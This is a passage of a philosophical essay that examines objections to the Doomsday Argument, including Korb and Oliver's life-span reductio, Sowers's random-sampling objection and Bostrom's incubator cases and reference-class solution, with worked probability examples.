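Korb and Oliver also try to reduce the argument to absurdity. They imagine you numbering the minutes of your life, starting from the one in which you first realised that the Doomsday Argument could apply to your own life span. If you treat the present minute as a random sample from all of these, they say, "you should expect to die before you finish reading this article". Bostrom credits the French mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye with first noticing that the argument seems to apply to individual lives.

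Bostrom first replies that Korb and Oliver have ignored the prior probability. A reader's age and health make death in the next half-hour extremely improbable, and even a considerable increase in that probability wouldn't make it likely.

That is true, but the numbers are less reassuring than he suggests. Suppose a reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any given year, and will either die within half an hour or live another 40 years. The prior probability of death within half an hour is about 1 in 17.5 million. But 40 years contain about 700,000 half-hours, so being in the first one multiplies the odds of imminent death by about 700,000, which gives the reader a 4% chance of dying before the end of the article. Korb and Oliver's conclusion doesn't follow, because this reader shouldn't *expect* to die, but a 4% risk is still absurdly high for a healthy person.

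Bostrom doesn't accept even a modest shift here. He argues that Korb and Oliver sample only observer-moments (short stretches of a person's life) in which the person is aware of the Doomsday Argument. They don't defend this choice of reference class. He also objects that their calculation leaves out everybody else.

### Outsiders

Bostrom's "outsiders" are observers who belong in the reference class but are missing from the calculation. He shows why they matter with an example about extraterrestrials. Suppose you know there are a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people over its whole history, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. Humanity is one of these civilisations, but you don't know which kind. Suppose the ordinary evidence about war, disease and so on gives a 5% probability that humanity is small, or odds of 1 to 19.

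You also know that you are human. All the civilisations together contain about 2 × 10²⁰ people. A person chosen at random from them is a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is one of the large civilisations, because there are then a thousand times as many humans. The odds that humanity is one of the small civilisations therefore fall to 1:19,000.

The final step takes into account that you are among the first 200 billion humans. As in the earlier calculation with FEW and MANY, this multiplies the odds by 1,000, so they return to 1 to 19. The probability of early extinction is then 5%, the same as before any reasoning about birth rank.

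The arithmetic is the same as with the Self-Indication Assumption, but this example doesn't need that assumption. All the people in it actually exist, so the Self-Sampling Assumption produces the cancellation by itself. Leslie therefore can't avoid the cancellation by denying that one's own existence is evidence for a larger population.

In the life-span case, the outsiders are moments in other people's lives. We know roughly how many people live long lives and how many die young. Since long lives contain more moments, the present moment is more likely to belong to a long life than to a short one, and this cancels the effect of its coming so early. The risk falls from 4% back to 1 in 17.5 million. This answers Korb and Oliver much better than the reply that appeals to priors.

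It also makes the Doomsday Argument depend on what else is in the universe. Bostrom points out, however, that the cancellation requires knowing what proportion of civilisations die out early. If we only suspect that there are other civilisations and have no idea how many of them die out early, our own early position is evidence that short-lived civilisations are more common than we thought, which raises our own risk of dying out early. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, reach a related conclusion for an infinite universe with infinitely many civilisations, where the Doomsday Argument applies only to causes that change the average lifetime of all civilisations, not to those that affect ours alone.

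The number of outsiders also matters. In a case from Bostrom's 1996 paper, a thousand people already exist, and a coin toss then adds one person if it lands tails or ten if it lands heads. If you learn that you are the first person the toss created, the probability of tails is 50.2%. It would be 65% if only ten people had existed beforehand, and 91% if nobody had. Bostrom writes in a draft of his reply to Korb and Oliver that the cancellation becomes more nearly exact as the number of outsiders increases.

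Leslie argues in *The End of the World* that outsiders need not be counted. In his chapter, Bostrom doesn't give Leslie's reasons but suspects that they come from Leslie's permissive view of the reference class. If the class contains only humans, there is no need to count extraterrestrials.

But someone who knew about the two million civilisations would then get a 98% probability of early extinction by sampling from humans and 5% by sampling from everybody, with the same evidence and the same prior. The Crick-and-Watson example raised the same difficulty. According to Bostrom's 1996 paper, Leslie also agreed that if a coin toss that creates either ten people or one were repeated many times, you should think you are probably in a group of ten, because the other groups would consist of real people. Those people are outsiders relative to your own toss, so this view fits badly with Leslie's refusal.

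## Does the argument need a real random draw, as Sowers says?

Most of Korb and Oliver's objections concern what follows from treating a birth rank as a random draw. In *The Demise of the Doomsday Argument* (*Mind*, 2002), George Sowers objects to treating it as one at all, because birth ranks come in order. Anyone born around now has a rank of about 60 billion, and nobody in ancient Rome could have had that rank. Bostrom's *Beyond the Doomsday Argument* quotes Sowers's requirement for genuine random sampling, that "all results are equally probable at any time a sample is taken". If the Doomsday Argument has to meet this requirement, it fails, because only one rank is available at any given time.

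### Counting until the boss returns

Sowers changes the urn example so that the balls start with no numbers. In the version that Franceschi quotes, you take out a ball every minute and mark it with its place in the order. You stop after an arbitrary time, and the last ball is number 7. Sowers says you learn nothing from this about which urn you have.

In another version, your boss asks you to find out whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You start counting, and your boss returns when you reach seven. You can report only that the urn holds at least seven balls. Sowers thinks we are in the same position and can say only that at least 60 billion people will ever have lived.

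Whether the count is evidence depends on what determines the boss's return. Suppose you remove one ball a minute and the boss is equally likely to return after any of the first 20 minutes, whatever the urn holds. The count is seven only if the boss returns after the seventh minute, which has a chance of 1/20 with either urn. If the urns were equally likely at first:

P(small urn | 7) = (1/20 × 1/2) ÷ (1/20 × 1/2 + 1/20 × 1/2) = 1/2

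If every count up to the urn's total is equally likely, the chances of a seven are the same as with the numbered balls, and the small urn again has a probability of 99.999%. But this assumption requires the boss to come back much sooner, on average, when the urn is small.

Bostrom prefers the second model because in the first, the count stays at ten once the small urn is empty, however long the boss stays away. With the times above, the boss has a 55% chance of finding a count of ten, because that is the count after every minute from the tenth to the twentieth. If human history worked like this, we should have expected a surprisingly large chance of being the last human. Bostrom removes this anomaly by stipulating that all counts are equally likely.

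We could also remove it by discarding the cases where the boss returns too late, since nobody will be asking about their birth rank after humanity has died out. Suppose the boss is equally likely to return after any of the first million minutes. Ten of those times are early enough for the small urn and all million are early enough for the large one, so the boss's returning in time favours the large urn by 100,000 to 1. A count of seven then favours the small urn by the same factor, which makes the odds even again.

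This is the cancellation that the Self-Indication Assumption produces. To get 99.999% instead, we have to assume that the boss was certain to return in time whichever urn it was. We can't use the boss story to decide which assumption is right for human beings, because the person counting is outside the urn and exists whatever it contains, while a person who asks about humanity's future is in the position of one of the balls.

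Adams (2007) finds a similar connection in *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments*. He reduces Sowers's thought experiment to a probability model and shows that it is identical to Dieks's earlier model. Adams rejects Sowers's claim to have shown that a living person isn't a random sample, but he leaves the status of the Doomsday Argument open because philosophers still dispute Dieks's refutation. In his notes in the *Preprint archive*, Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of the Self-Indication Assumption but acknowledges that Dieks would deny it.

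### Credences without a lottery

Bostrom's main reply is that the Doomsday Argument doesn't need a physical lottery, or a "time-traveling quantum stork" that delivers people to random centuries. The Self-Sampling Assumption is a rule about credences. If you know that a fraction p of your reference class has some property, and know nothing else that bears on whether you have it, your credence that you have it should be p.

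Suppose 30% of people carry a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. Unless you have had your DNA tested, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers have different minds and experiences from everybody else. Brewer and colleagues make the same point with a game show. If a prize is behind one of three doors, you can give each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anybody chose the door at random.

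These examples show that Sowers's requirement is too strict, but not that it is reasonable to apply the Self-Sampling Assumption to birth ranks, where the number of "doors" depends on which hypothesis is true.

Sober objects that urn models are reasonable only where they represent an actual chance process. Leslie had anticipated this complaint in *The End of the World*, and pointed out that we use urns to reason about many things that don't involve urns. If Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, and Jim has had twenty accidents while Mike has had none, we can compare this with drawing Jim's name from an urn twenty times in a row. If an arrow hits you on a small island, we can ask how likely a random shot was to land on your square foot. Sober replies that drivers have tendencies to crash, and archers have tendencies to aim or to shoot at random, but nothing has a tendency to assign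 people to dates in human history.

Sober also argues that Leslie's sampling assumption leads to a false prediction. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, an orchestra as a teenager, a sailing club when he moved to Wisconsin, and later the American Philosophical Association. Suppose these organisations are all equally old and still exist. According to Sober, Leslie's reasoning implies that the ones he joined earlier will tend to disappear sooner. Sober expects no such pattern, unless joining an organisation starts a process that later destroys it.

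Sober has no data on this, but he is surely right about the clubs. It's less clear that the example tests Leslie's assumption. A member picked at random from a club's whole history would tend to have a higher membership number if the club eventually enrolled more people. Sober instead follows one person through clubs of the same age, and the order in which he joined them depends on his own age and interests. The example shows that he isn't a random member of his clubs, but not what he should believe if he had forgotten when he joined. Still, Sober knows when he joined, just as we know roughly when we were born, and Leslie needs a reason to treat our birth dates as random when Sober's joining dates are not.

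Franceschi rejects one step in Sowers's argument, from "the numbers come in order" to "the number isn't random". He imagines a device attached to an urn that holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls. The device secretly draws a ball at random, then ejects the balls in order, one per second, until it reaches the number it drew. If it stops at 5, the probability that the urn holds only ten balls rises from 50% to 99%. From the outside, the device looks the same as Sowers's procedure with the marker.

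The difference is the secret draw. In an earlier version of his paper, Franceschi says we can't be sure whether anything like it took place before humanity began, and that Sowers's talk of a "demise" is therefore too strong. Franceschi's reply makes the argument depend on such a draw, but Bostrom says the argument doesn't need one.

Franceschi's own solution combines two analogies. Either all the balls are in the urn when you draw, as Leslie's argument requires, or more arrive afterwards, in which case you learn nothing about them from your draw. Franceschi finds no objective reason to prefer either, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. He then splits each case by whether a more advanced human subspecies succeeds ours. Only one of the four cases is frightening, the one where all the balls are there from the start and we have no successors. He therefore gives the frightening case a probability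 of 1/4 and the reassuring ones together 3/4.

The probability of one half for each analogy reflects a lack of evidence about which is correct. It would be the same however dangerous the world was, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of extinction. Also, even if all the balls are in the urn from the start, there may be 1,000 of them, and Leslie's argument changes only the probability that there are ten.

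### Not knowing the date

Sowers has another argument for leaving the odds unchanged. He says that in our situation "my rank is n" is equivalent to "there are at least n persons who will ever have existed". The second statement is certain whether FEW or MANY is true, so it isn't evidence for either.

Bostrom answers that "your rank is n" and "at least n people have existed" aren't equivalent. The first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. For example, at least one person has existed, but you are not the first person. The Doomsday Argument uses the stronger statement, that your rank is n, and Sowers can't discard part of that evidence just because the rest is neutral.

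This reply is correct, but one can reach Sowers's result without his mistake. Neal (2006) sees no need to treat people as random samples in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. His evidence is that someone exists with all of your memories. Births after yours don't affect the probability that such a person exists at your place in history, so that probability is the same under FEW and MANY. As Brewer and colleagues explain, this removes the factor of 1/N and leaves only the requirement that the total be at least your birth rank. They reject Neal's approach, however, because they think it favours universes full of life too strongly.

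Bostrom's next test is the amnesia chamber, where you have forgotten your birth rank. He adds a bomb at the centre of the Earth, randomly set to go off after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births. To avoid any shift, Sowers needs the probability of being among the first 100 billion to be 1 even if the bomb goes off later. But if 100 trillion people sat in the chamber and reasoned this way, 99.9% of them would be certain of something false. Further evidence couldn't correct them, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero.

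Sowers could reply that he is talking about people who know when they live. Bostrom answers, as he did in 1996, that the order in which one learns the evidence shouldn't matter.

Another question is how much a person could forget. In a 1998 message, Bostrom applies the method to birthdays. If you forgot yours, you would put the chance that you were born in March at about 1/12. He admits that the method doesn't work for every probability. Hanson doubted that anyone could make him forget enough to wonder whether he was a Martian living in 2200 and still leave him recognisably Robin Hanson. Bostrom replied that the chamber gives only a lower bound on who belongs in the reference class. That reply doesn't settle whether our distant descendants, who make up most of the difference between FEW and MANY, belong in the class.

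Bostrom's incubator cases avoid this problem by describing people who begin life without knowing where they are. A dungeon has 100 numbered cells. A machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person in each of the first ten cells, and if it lands heads, one person in each of the hundred. The people know these rules but don't learn their cell numbers until noon. The machine kills them at the end of the day.

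In the morning, a person gives heads and tails equal credence. The chance of being in one of the first ten cells is 1 on tails and 1/10 on heads. If the person learns at noon that their number is between 1 and 10, then:

P(tails | cells 1–10) = (1 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1/2 + 1/10 × 1/2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

In the second version, the machine creates one person a day. The first wakes in cell 1, learns the cell's number at noon and dies that night. The second wakes in cell 2 the next day, and so on for ten days or a hundred. This version has the feature Sowers objects to, because somebody can be in cell 7 only on the seventh day. But in the morning the occupant knows neither the day nor the cell, and so cannot use the connection between them. Bostrom concludes that the credences should be the same in both versions.

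Sowers would need to explain why creating people on different days makes a difference, and doesn't do so in the passages Bostrom quotes. The comparison doesn't prove that 10/11 is right, though, because someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption also treats the two versions alike, yet gets 1/2 in both.

An online forum post, *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, makes an objection similar to Sowers's. It says that treating yourself as typical of all past and future humans "violates causality", because it requires reliable information about events that haven't happened yet. The people in the daily incubator don't need such information, because they can work out the chances given heads and given tails from the rules, without knowing how the coin landed.

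The objection is more serious if the machine doesn't toss the coin until the evening of the tenth day. The occupant of cell 7 would then be 91% confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land tails. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) starts from the principle that our credences should usually match the chances we know, develops a version of it for some exceptional cases, and uses that version to defuse the Doomsday Argument. This principle is a better reason to resist the shift than the lack of a random draw, because it relies on something the occupant knows about the coin.

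### More than one reasonable answer

Bostrom rejects Sowers's criticism, but he doesn't think the Doomsday Argument succeeds. His solution replaces whole observers with observer-moments. Under what he calls the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

In the incubator, people wake up in the morning not knowing their cell numbers, but by the afternoon they know them. Those in cells 11 to 100 then also know that the coin landed heads, while those in the first ten cells are still unsure. Bostrom thinks these differences make it reasonable to put the three kinds of observer-moment into separate reference classes.

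Someone who has just learned that they are in cell 7 belongs to a class containing only afternoon observer-moments in cells 1 to 10. Whichever way the coin landed, one tenth of that class is in cell 7, so the cell number doesn't favour heads or tails, and their credence in tails remains 1/2. If all the observer-moments belong to a single class instead, their credence in tails rises to 10/11.

| How the person reasons | Tails, in the morning | Tails, after learning "cell 7" |
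|---|---|---|
| One reference class for everybody | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| Separate classes for morning and afternoon | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One class, plus the Self-Indication Assumption | 1/11 | 1/2 |

The second row looks like a violation of Bayes' theorem, because in the morning this person would have said that being in cell 7 makes tails ten times as likely as heads. Bostrom's explanation is that at noon the person gains some information but also loses the information "I am currently ignorant about which cell I am in". Losing such information usually makes no difference, but he thinks it may matter here, where the evidence concerns one's own position.

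Bostrom applies the same reasoning to humanity. People alive today are in a very different position from people born after the 200 billionth human, who could know that FEW is false. If we put the two groups in different classes, our birth rank doesn't change the probability of FEW, and a prior of 5% remains 5%. Bostrom thinks other choices of class are also reasonable, including the single class that produces the shift, so he calls the Doomsday Argument "inconclusive". It may persuade people who start with certain priors about their own position, but nobody is irrational for rejecting it.

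Two papers from 2026 disagree about how narrow the reference class should be. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, want it to be as narrow as possible. They say you should reason as if you were chosen at random only from observers, at particular instants, who share all your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They give more weight to possible universes that contain more of these observers, and they reject the charge that such reasoning commits a "selection fallacy". Their subject is cosmology, but applying their rule to birth ranks removes the doomsday shift. People in the distant future won't share your beliefs about what year it is, so adding more of them doesn't make your own position less probable.

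Azhar and colleagues also describe an example from Garriga and Vilenkin in which the answer depends on who is asking. A universe has equal numbers of large and small civilisations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilisation. An astronomer should give each size a probability of 1/2, because half of all astronomers live in each kind. An ordinary citizen should expect to be in a large one, because most citizens are. Both are right, but they are different people with different evidence, so the example doesn't show that one person can choose between two classes, as Bostrom allows.

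Brewer and colleagues require a class large enough for the question, include all humans in it, and accept the shift. Both papers agree with Bostrom that no real random draw is necessary, but they reach opposite conclusions about birth rank.

Bostrom's solution gives Sowers much of what he wanted. With the narrow class, the probability of being in one of the first ten cells is 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bostrom called the corresponding assignment in the amnesia chamber unreasonable. He can say that it's unreasonable only for people who don't know where they are, but then he can't insist that what holds inside the chamber must hold outside it. His earlier claim that the order of learning shouldn't matter is much weaker as a result.

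Sowers and Bostrom still disagree about the people who accept the shift. Sowers calls the Doomsday Argument "fallacious", so in his view these people are mistaken. Bostrom thinks they have made a permissible choice of reference class.

Bostrom's permissive view is also open to an objection he raises against Sowers, that anyone who follows Sowers and bets accordingly can be systematically exploited. Suppose a person in the incubator uses separate classes for morning and afternoon. In the morning, a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, with a full refund if the person's cell number is above 10. A fair price is 10/11 of a pound, or about 91p. If the person learns in the afternoon that they are in cell 7, they consider the ticket worth only 50p and will sell it back at that price. They lose 41p whenever their cell is one of the first ten, however the coin landed, and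 otherwise get their money back. Losing the information about their earlier ignorance may explain why they changed their mind, but it doesn't prevent the loss. People who use a single class avoid the loss, with or without the Self-Indication Assumption, because they would buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon at the same price.
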